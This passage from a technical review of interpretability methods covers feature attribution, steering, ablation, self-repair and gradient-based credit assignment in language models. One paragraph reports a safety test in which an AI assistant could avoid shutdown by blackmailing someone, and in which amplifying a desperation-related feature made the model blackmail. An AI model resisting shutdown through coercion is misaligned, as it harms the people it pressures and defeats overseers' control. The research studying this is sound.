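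Features in the middle can have triggers and effects despite the dip there. In the example network, A's feature has an exact trigger and a clear effect, yet it would score 0 on both sides because $d$ is separate from the inputs and the output.

Some features without a clear token meaning affect attention instead, a role that neither list of tokens would show. Liu and Deng computed how each decoder direction would change the queries and keys of the next layer's heads. In Gemma-2-9B, 54% of features were what they call query specialists, which would direct over 95% of some head's attention to ten features. In Llama, the figure was 9.8%. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention pattern far more than removing a control feature did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161 depending on the layer.

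Liu and Deng tested the output lists by ablation. They took the text that activates a semantic feature most, cut it off at the token where the feature peaks, set the feature to zero and measured the change in the logit of its top output token. For comparison, they set to zero a non-semantic feature from the same layer that was active at the same token and had a decoder direction of nearly the same length. The table below gives the median changes for six of the sixteen layers tested.

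| Model and layer | Semantic feature | Control feature | Pairs in which the semantic feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

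The output lists therefore predict effects, but the control probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations, and they chose the texts that most activate each semantic feature, so removing the control feature probably removed a smaller vector. The ablation also can't test the input lists, because it removes what a feature writes. For those lists, Liu and Deng used the judge model to confirm that the tokens belong together, but not that they activate the feature.

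### Choosing features to steer

The mismatch matters most for steering, where researchers change a feature's value to change what the model writes. They often choose the feature by its activating texts. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov tested whether this works by giving 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B two scores. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that activate it most that are also among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the prompt "In my experience," and measured the change in

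$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p,$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third this pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. One feature in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Moderate steering with this feature had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 with the logit-lens token "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

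The near-zero output scores in early layers and Liu and Deng's ablations are both consistent with early features having real but small effects on particular words. In those ablations, removing a layer-5 feature changed a logit by 1.36, but a change of that size multiplies a token's odds by only about four, so a very unlikely token stays unlikely.

Arad and colleagues then counted how many of a feature's logit-lens tokens appeared in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Late features steer better, but that explains only part of the difference, since late features as a group averaged about 0.8. The output score and this count use the same list of tokens, so some agreement between them is expected.

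AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model rates steered texts, is a more independent test. On an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are gains of 86% and 21% over the unfiltered results. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, measured against lower figures published with AxBench. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 at both layers.

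Even the logit lens can fail to separate features with different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features in an Anthropic model that are both active when it is asked what colour grass is. Both have green-related activating texts and green-related logit-lens tokens, but inhibiting one changes the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect. They differ because the first feeds later features for naming colours, while the second feeds later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. Consistent with this, inhibiting the second changed the answer to a question about green's hex value.

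Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features that look alike. In each group, only one feature steers the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the rank of that feature from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and logit-lens tokens | 0.446 |
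| Activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Goel and colleagues found the later features by multiplying the connection weights by statistics on how often features are active together, which gives more weight to connections the model uses in practice. Adding these features helped several times as much as adding logit-lens tokens, although 0.355 is still far from 0. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard descriptions, because the researchers chose groups of features for which these look alike. The result supports the idea that the later features a feature connects to directly help predict its effects, but ten groups are too few to estimate precisely how much.

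They also tried this in a safety test of Claude Haiku 4.5, in which an AI assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features for acting on desperation and not just talking about it. That feature was also the only one that made the model blackmail someone when amplified.

### Activation size and importance

The most active features may not be the ones that matter most. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tests this in networks trained to report several independent properties of an input through separate outputs. One small MLP received 32 binary inputs and had to report the value of one of them (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). It learned both perfectly, so both have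 the same role once the network has computed them.

To measure how strongly the network represents a feature $f$, Lampinen and colleagues predicted the activations $\phi(x)$ from the feature's value with a linear map $W_f$ and calculated the share of variance explained,

$$R_f^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|W_f f(x) - \phi(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi(x)\|^2},$$

after subtracting the average activation. In the layer before the output, the easy feature explained far more variance than the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Features that were rare in the training data also explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty, and in transformers that reported several features in sequence, the earlier ones generally explained more.

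Two features can affect the output equally even when one accounts for much more of a layer's variance. Suppose a layer stores two independent features on separate coordinates, the first as +3 or −3 and the second as +1 or −1. If the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 3, both change the output by the same amount. But the first accounts for 9/10 of the layer's variance, because variance grows with the square of a feature's size.

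Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the hard feature matters even though it is small. Moving the activations along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one. This reversal took a smaller change in the activations than reversing the answers about the easy feature.

Any method that ranks features by the size of their activations can therefore miss important ones. The clearest example is principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance. With only the top two components, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four components were kept. SAEs probably have the same problem, since their training penalises errors in proportion to their squared size. In the calculation above, leaving out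 the first feature would add nine times as much to the penalty as leaving out the second. The problem with ranking by size also supports Arora and colleagues' objection to comparisons in which Ameisen and colleagues removed the least active neurons.

A fixed rule can't correct for this, because the bias isn't always towards easy features. In one task, image networks with residual connections represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, although they learned colour first. *Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up, argues that analysing representations is still useful because the features that stand out do affect behaviour, but warns that a complete account may require knowing in advance which features to look for.

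### Steering outside the normal range

Most of the evidence on what features do comes from interventions, which can put a network into states that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that researchers sometimes multiply a feature by as much as 15. They found that patching and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction both moved activations away from their natural distribution, as did other common methods. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if the intervention activates a pathway that the network never otherwise uses, the network may produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

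In the example network, D is such a pathway. On the input (0, 0), adding 1 to $d$ just after A runs gives an output of 3, through B and C as usual. If the 1 is added after B has run, $e$ stays at 0, C writes nothing, and D writes 2. The output still rises, but only through D, which writes nothing on any real input. The values of $d$ and $e$ are each normal, but the combination never occurs, so keeping each value within its usual range does not prevent D from activating.

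Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied the problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so any intervention that depended on them worked by the wrong mechanism. Measuring how far an intervention moved the activations from natural ones didn't identify these cases. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to keep activations closer to natural ones than interventions that succeeded normally.

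A test that reset later neurons to their ranges on natural prompts and measured how much of the answer disappeared worked much better. It scored 0.82 or more (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, as in the example network, it scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

Without planted pathways, the test found almost no suspicious successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models (at most 0.8%). In Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of the successes on a grammar task when Liu and Chen searched for effective directions outside those that normally carry the information. This suggests that ordinary interventions usually work through normal mechanisms, but that searching for any direction that changes the output can turn up abnormal ones. Since the test often misses unusual combinations,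 the low figures could be underestimates.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers a different reply, based on experiments on how Gemma 3 states its confidence in an answer. Steering, patching and adding noise moved the activations about equally far at two adjacent token positions, but the effects on the stated confidence were very different between the two positions. This is good evidence against general disruption, which should have affected both positions similarly. It doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, which could also depend on one position.

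The difference between early and late features also appears without steering features far beyond their usual values. Liu and Deng set features to zero, the value an SAE feature has on most inputs, and still found larger effects on the output in later layers. But zero can also be abnormal when the feature would normally be active given the rest of the network's state.

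## What removing a component shows

When two rules attribute a feature to different components, researchers often use ablation to decide between them. An ablation shows how much the output depends on a component when the rest of the network stays in place and can respond to the removal. In the example network, the input (1, 1) gives an output of 3. Removing either A or C lowers the output by 3, removing B lowers it by 1, and removing D doesn't change it.

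B gets a low score, even though everything that reaches the output on this input passes through it, because D compensates when B is removed. Without B, $e$ stays at 0 and C writes nothing, but $d$ now exceeds $e$ by 1, so D writes $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ and replaces two thirds of the lost output. A and C get the same score, although A computes the AND of the inputs and C only triples a copy of it. Testing more inputs wouldn't distinguish A from C, because no component writes anything on the other three inputs, so removing one changes nothing. A large effect therefore shows that the output depends on a component, but not whether the component computes the feature or copies it.

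### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define direct, indirect and total effects with the tools of causal inference. Let $z$ be the component's normal output and $z'$ its replacement. Let $m$ be the normal outputs of all the other components and $m'$ their outputs after the replacement. With $Y$ as the network's output, the effects are

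$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(z', m') - Y(z, m), \qquad \mathrm{DE} = Y(z', m) - Y(z, m), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = Y(z, m') - Y(z, m).$$

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect (TE) of removing a component. The direct effect (DE) is the effect of removing it while holding the other components at their normal outputs. The indirect effect (IE) is the effect of letting the other components respond to the removal while keeping the component's own contribution to the output. If the output is a plain sum of what the components write, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

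| Loss of output on (1, 1) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Indirect effect | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total effect | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total effect once B is gone | 2 | – | 0 | 2 |

The first row matches direct logit attribution, which is the direct effect of zeroing a component if one ignores normalisation. The last row shows how much a component's total effect depends on what else is in the network. With B removed, D produces all of the remaining output and C does nothing.

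Terminology varies between papers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) calls the whole change in the output an indirect effect because it is the part of the input's effect that passes through the component.

*Path patching* measures a component's effect along chosen paths. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how GPT-2 Small finishes a sentence with the correct one of two names. They run the model on one sentence, but along some of the paths leading out of an attention head, they replace the head's output with its output on another sentence. All other paths carry the original output. The paths they call direct can pass through MLPs on the way to the model's output, but not through other heads, so what counts as direct depends on which components the researcher treats as separate steps.

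In the example network, setting B's output to 0 only on the path to C lowers the network's output by 3, and doing so only on the path to D raises it by 2. These effects add up to the loss of 1 from removing B. The effects of cutting A's paths are not additive. Cutting the path to B lowers the output by 1 and cutting the path to D doesn't change it, but cutting both lowers it by 3, because D can replace the lost output only if it still receives $d$.

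### What goes in the component's place

Researchers can replace a component's output with zero, its average output, or its output on a randomly chosen input. The last is called resample ablation. The choice of replacement affects the scores even in the example network. In the table below, the four inputs are equally common, and the last row averages over replacements taken from each of the four.

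| Loss of output on (1, 1) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Resample | 2.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0 |

Mean ablation makes A and C look less important because it leaves a quarter of their output in place. It makes B look more important, because with 0.25 left in $e$, D writes only 1 instead of 2.

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced outputs with their averages over a reference set of sentences. In every sentence of their task, one of two names appears twice, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. They therefore used reference sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. Mean ablation removes only the information that varies within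 the reference set, so a component can seem unimportant because the set was too uniform.

An average can also be a value that the component never produces. Mueller gives the example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is at the centre, where no activations fall. GPT-J's number representations might have this problem, since they also lie on circles. Resampling uses only real outputs, but these don't fit the rest of the run, and the results vary a lot depending on which input the outputs come from. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 replacement prompts for this reason.

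The choice of baseline may not matter much for the components with the largest direct contributions. Oskin removed these components under each of the three baselines, and the share of predictions that changed differed by at most seven percentage points.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Real models contain components that behave like D. Wang and colleagues found three heads in layers 9 and 10 of GPT-2 Small, the *name movers*, that attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they removed these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name, which they called *backup name movers*, began to copy it. They also found two *negative name movers*, which attend to the name and make it less likely.

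When the name movers are removed, the negative heads account for 39% of the repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023), because they have less to suppress. The backup heads instead add support for the name. A network can therefore compensate for the loss of a component without another component taking over its role.

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in a 7-billion-parameter language model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, when they removed the attention output at layer 18, the attention output at layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally push down the most likely token, also pushed it down less. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training,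 so dropout can't explain self-repair in general.

A removal with no effect is therefore ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component's contribution and $f$ is the response of later components. If $f$ is always $-x$, the later components cancel the contribution and $y$ is 0 with or without it. If $f$ is normally 0 but supplies the missing value when $x$ is removed, $y$ keeps its normal value. The total effect of removing $x$ is zero in both cases, but the output normally contains the component's contribution only in the second.

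The component responsible for an output could be the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates after an ablation, here called D. The intact network seems the better guide for attribution, because it would be strange to credit D with an output to which it adds nothing before the ablation. But someone who wants to remove the behaviour needs to know about D as well.

### Repair of single heads

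Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the repair of individual heads on general text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

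Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete and irregular. The repair for a single head could be much smaller than the head's direct effect on one token and much larger on another, so removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. They think circuits can still be discovered, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that they would rank near the top even if their importance were greatly underestimated. Borderline components, however, could easily end up on the wrong side of a threshold.

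Their formula covers only the repair of direct effects. In the example network, B has no direct effect, so removing it scores $-1 - 0 = -1$. This score would count as additional damage, although D has replaced 2 of the 3 that C no longer writes.

Some of the repair doesn't come from later components responding at all. Removing a head usually makes the final residual stream shorter, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and all the other contributions grow. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

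$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than a third of the head's contribution.

On average, the change in the divisor made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect was largest, though Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as rough. How often the divisor shrank also varied with the baseline for one head in Pythia-160M, from 91% of such tokens with resampling to 99% with means and 100% with zeros. Freezing the divisor during the ablation prevents this compensation.

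Neurons that normally oppose a head also contribute to the repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron in the last MLP compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved varied with the text, so it would be hard to make a fixed list of the neurons that compensate for a given head.

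"Backup" may also be a misleading name for the heads in GPT-2 Small. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads copy names on ordinary text as well. In Wang and colleagues' task, the heads also began copying names when they received the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and the name movers, which come earlier, normally remove the signal after copying the name. D is similar, since it responds to a $d$ that has no copy in $e$. Not all heads can work this way, because some with more basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have any backup.

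### Corrections in ordinary runs

Even without an intervention, later layers also undo part of what earlier ones write. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with average cosine similarities mostly between −0.3 and −0.15. Layers further apart didn't show this pattern.

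To test whether one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of a layer's output before the next layer read it. The next layer opposed the output more strongly as its size increased. When they removed the output completely, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the removed output, especially early in the network. An ablation can therefore cause a layer that normally corrects another layer's output to replace it instead, although they note that the replacement could be a separate mechanism that only appears in abnormal states.

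The corrections are selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer's response with a matrix of derivatives and looked at the directions that made up most of the earlier layer's output. The next layer cancelled many of these directions almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The researchers suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, cancels the wrong ones, but they haven't tested this directly. If they are right, removing the layer that writes a feature will have little effect when the next layer would have cancelled that feature anyway. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so its backup heads need a different explanation.

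### How far contributions overstate removal

If later components respond to a removal, adding up the removed components' direct contributions should misestimate its effect. Oskin measured this error in the GPT-2-sized model by removing the top contributors to a prediction and comparing the drop in the predicted token's logit with the sum of their contributions. The logit fell by 42% of that sum when Oskin removed 4 components, 50% for 16 and 47% for 64, so the contributions overstated the effect of removal by a factor of about two.

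Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different once the others are removed. But Oskin measured it in the raw logit, so some of it probably comes from the smaller divisor that Rushing and Nanda describe. Oskin prefers to judge damage by the margin between the predicted token and its strongest rival, because a change shared by all logits cancels out. A smaller divisor still enlarges the margin, but only in proportion to the margin's size. The choice of measure matters more in other models, such as the released GPT-2, where in up to 45% of cases a removal appeared to hurt the prediction by one measure and help it by the other.

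A single component's contribution still helps predict the effect of removing it. Removing a component credited with less than 5% of the total push towards a token reduced the token's score by about a third of a logit, while removing one credited with more than 15% reduced it by over two logits. The overall correlation between credited share and this reduction was 0.60.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, reportedly found a higher correlation, about 0.8, between the attribution scores of SAE features and the effects of ablating them. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, so the figure would apply to features at that depth and not to the heads and MLPs that write them. The figure would also be compatible with an overstatement like Oskin's, because the correlation would be 1 even if every removal had exactly half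 the effect the attributions predicted.

Oskin also compared three ways of counting the components behind a prediction. In the median case, 53 components supplied 90% of the net contribution, removing the top 13 was enough to change the prediction, and 8 could produce it with every other component at that position set to zero. Keeping the 8 largest contributors instead reproduced the prediction only 7% of the time. Contribution, necessity and sufficiency are different properties, and a component can have one without the others.

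### Causes that removal misses

Mueller argues that ablation inherits known problems from the counterfactual theory of causation, which says that an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. One such problem is *overdetermination*. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. The bottle would have shattered with either rock alone, so on this theory the shattering depends on neither.

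Removing components one at a time can miss their effect if a later component's response levels off. Suppose two components write $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a third computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a_1 - a_2)$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. It stays at 1 if either input alone drops to 0, and falls to 0 only if both do, so someone who removes one component at a time would conclude that neither matters.

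Under a common standard for explanations, removing the components an explanation calls important should hurt performance, and removing the others should not. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) makes the related criticism that this standard assumes the effect of removing one component doesn't depend on whether another is present. The paper also describes an early study of BERT, an older language model, in which removing most of the 144 heads one at a time had little effect. That result could mean that most heads are unimportant or that many are redundant.

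Mueller conceded in 2024 that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push in the same direction, their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference.

Oskin has since found something close to overdetermination in the GPT-2-sized model. Oskin searched twice for a small set of components sufficient for the same prediction, starting once from the top contributors and once from a random set. When both searches succeeded, the two resulting sets shared no components about a fifth of the time. This shows that different sets can produce the same prediction on their own, but not that removing either set from the intact model would have no effect, because zeroing everything else also removes the components that support rival tokens.

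In *preemption*, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers had missed. Backup heads, the Hydra effect and component D are examples. Mueller writes that removing single components would reveal the first cause but not the backup, which is true only if the backup is incomplete. Removing B causes a net loss of 1 because D replaces only 2 of the 3 lost. If D multiplied by 6 instead of 4, it would replace all 3, and removing B would cause no net loss.

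### Dependence along a chain

Mueller's other objection is that counterfactual dependence isn't always *transitive*, so the last event in a chain of causes may not depend on the first. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. But the hiker doesn't survive because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger.

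The modified example network, in which D multiplies by 6, has the same structure. Removing B lowers what C writes from 3 to 0, and removing C lowers the output from 3 to 0. But removing B leaves the output at 3, because D compensates. A circuit diagram could correctly show arrows from B to C and from C to the output, but a reader who followed them would wrongly expect the output to depend on B.

Mueller cites conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence is transitive. One set requires that the first component can produce every value of the middle one, and that every path from the first to the last goes through the middle one. Single heads and neurons in a transformer will rarely meet the second condition, because information can bypass them through the residual stream. The whole stream at one layer would meet it, but is too large a unit to reveal much about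 where a feature belongs. Mueller therefore recommends treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects.

### Remedies

Preemption is the easier problem, since one can remove the components already found and test the rest again. In the original example network, D's effect rises from 0 to 2 once B is removed. This second round also separates A from C, because removing A now has an effect of 2 and removing C has an effect of 0. It still doesn't show that A computes the feature, because removing a component that had copied $d$ from somewhere earlier would have the same effect.

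Overdetermination calls for removing components in groups, and there are far too many groups to test them all. The heads of GPT-2 Small alone give $2^{144}$ combinations. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which add one component at a time, and the search for damaging combinations that Bushnaq and colleagues later built into VPD is another way to reduce the number of tests. (Shapley values average a component's effect over the possible combinations of the others.)

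Mueller also suggests switching components on as well as off. A component would then count as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. This works for the component whose response levels off, because when both inputs start at 0, raising either one to 1 produces the full result. But the test can also count too many components as causes, such as D, which no real input activates.

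Varied prompts can help separate causes that usually act together. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political ones, where both help the model predict the name of a country. The two might look redundant on a narrow set of questions, but a broader set would contain prompts that activate only one of them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues proposed in 2026 that researchers state more exactly what they are estimating and which interventions they use. They argue that an ablation supports the claim that removing a circuit changes a chosen measure on the tested prompts, but not the claim that the behaviour is located only in that circuit. Several hypotheses may fit all the available evidence equally well. For example, if a researcher can only zero one component at a time and observe $o$, the evidence fits "A computes the AND" and "C computes the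 AND" equally well.

The most useful change for attribution by origin is to measure a component's effect on the feature instead of on the model's final output. Mueller demonstrates this on a circuit for continuing numbered lists, which other researchers had found in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a layer-3 feature for the next item in a sequence, but nothing led into it because the method had kept only components that affected the final prediction. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target. The new circuit had features for particular numbers in layer 0, for sequences of numbers in layer 1 and for increasing sequences in layer 2, all leading to the layer-3 feature.

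In the example network, removing A changes $d$ from 1 to 0, while removing B, C or D leaves $d$ unchanged. If the target is $e$ instead, removing either A or B changes it. Measuring the feature after each removal therefore picks out the components that help to produce it and excludes those that only use it. This method can't distinguish the component that computes the feature from those that supply its inputs, because setting $x_1$ to 0 also changes $d$ to 0.

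## Formulas that divide credit among several components

On the input (1, 1), the output of the example network depends on A, B and C, so one could divide the credit among them instead of crediting only one. Several formulas do this, and they give different shares. Most of them come from research on other kinds of attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the same techniques to credit a model's output to parts of its input, to training examples and to components.

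### Gradient times activation

The cheapest formula is the activation times derivative that ADAG and CODEC use, $a_i \cdot \partial y / \partial a_i$ for a component's output $a_i$ and the model's output $y$. A single backward pass gives this score for every component. *Attribution patching* is a version for comparing two prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* gives it as

$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

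where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one and $L$ the measure of behaviour. The score estimates what activation patching would find. Patching the connections between components takes one run each, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the gradient version needs only a small fixed number of runs for all of them.

B scores 3, although removing it lowers the output by only 1. The derivative excludes D's response because D stays inactive when $e$ changes slightly. Gradients can also be too small. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2. The function is flat at $x = 2$, so $x$ scores 0 there.

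In language models, too, the error comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the model's output as the neuron changes. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang instead add a second-derivative term calculated through the whole network, which takes about three times as much computation as a backward pass. Applying this correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

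A single step of this correction wouldn't help with B. As a function of $e$, the output consists of two straight lines that meet at 0.5, so its second derivative at $e = 1$ is 0.

Another approach measures a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, and that many components' errors on a prompt have the same sign. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, their correction lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same time checking the largest estimates. The method still estimates the effect of patching one component at a time, so self-repair would distort even a perfect estimate.

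### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by averaging the derivative along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In the example network, gradient times input gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 3 each, for a total of 6, while the output is only 3. With integrated gradients, the derivative with respect to each input is 0 on the first half of the line from (0, 0) to the input and 3 on the second half, so each input gets 1.5.

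Researchers score components instead of inputs by treating activations as the inputs to the layers that follow. For B, we hold A's output at 1 and raise $e$ from 0 to 1. While $e$ is below 0.5, raising it adds 3 per unit through C and subtracts 4 per unit through D, so the derivative is −1. Above 0.5, the derivative is 3. The average over the whole range is 1, so B scores 1.

This exactly equals the effect of removing B, because integrating a derivative between two points gives the change between them. Integrated gradients are therefore a slow way to ablate one component at a time. A commenter made this point under *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that defends the method. The reply was that the method saves time when measuring every connection between two layers. With $n$ features per layer, ablation takes about $n^2$ forward passes, while the computation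 needed for integrated gradients grows only in proportion to $n$.

The saving comes from moving many features along the same line, which can change the scores. If $d$ and $e$ rise from 0 to 1 together, D never activates, so $e$ gets 3, $d$ gets 0, and B's score is 3 instead of 1. Both scores are correct, but the 1 includes D's response to a state that no real input produces, while the 3 covers only states in which $e$ is an exact copy of $d$.

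Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations to attribute an output to its inputs. Scoring the components of a large model can take far more computation. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

### Do the axioms settle it?

Sundararajan and colleagues justify their formula with axioms. Besides completeness, they require that a variable the function doesn't depend on gets a score of 0 (the dummy axiom), that the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of the two functions' scores (linearity), and that two networks computing the same function give their inputs the same scores (implementation invariance). They use a result from economics that only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy all of these axioms. The straight line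 is the only single path that also treats interchangeable variables alike.

Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the claims with different sets of axioms. Apollo Research proposes adding a requirement that if one rotates a layer's coordinates so that one axis points along the activation vector, that axis should get all the credit. Only the straight-line path guarantees this. The requirement makes sense for directions in a layer, which has no natural coordinates, but it seems less compelling for heads and MLPs, whose boundaries the architecture fixes.

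No set of axioms determines the baseline. If $e$ starts from its average of 0.25 instead of 0, and $d$ is still held at 1, B scores 1.25. Apollo Research says it has no principled way to choose a baseline. Using averages as baselines also breaks completeness across layers, because a layer's average output usually isn't its output on the average input.

Whether attributions must be complete is disputed. Another commenter on the post saw no need for it, while Apollo Research replied that scores without any such limit hardly count as attributions. The commenter has a point when components form a chain. Removing either A or C lowers the output by 3, and nothing about the network requires these two effects to add up to 3. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also reports a theorem that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at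 inferring how a model responds to local changes. The paper's own method learns an order in which to keep components instead of dividing the output among them, and it significantly outperformed both gradient formulas on a benchmark for finding circuits.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Here the members are components, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the components in $S$ are left in place. One adds the components in some order, records how much each changes the output on arrival, and averages over all $n!$ orders:

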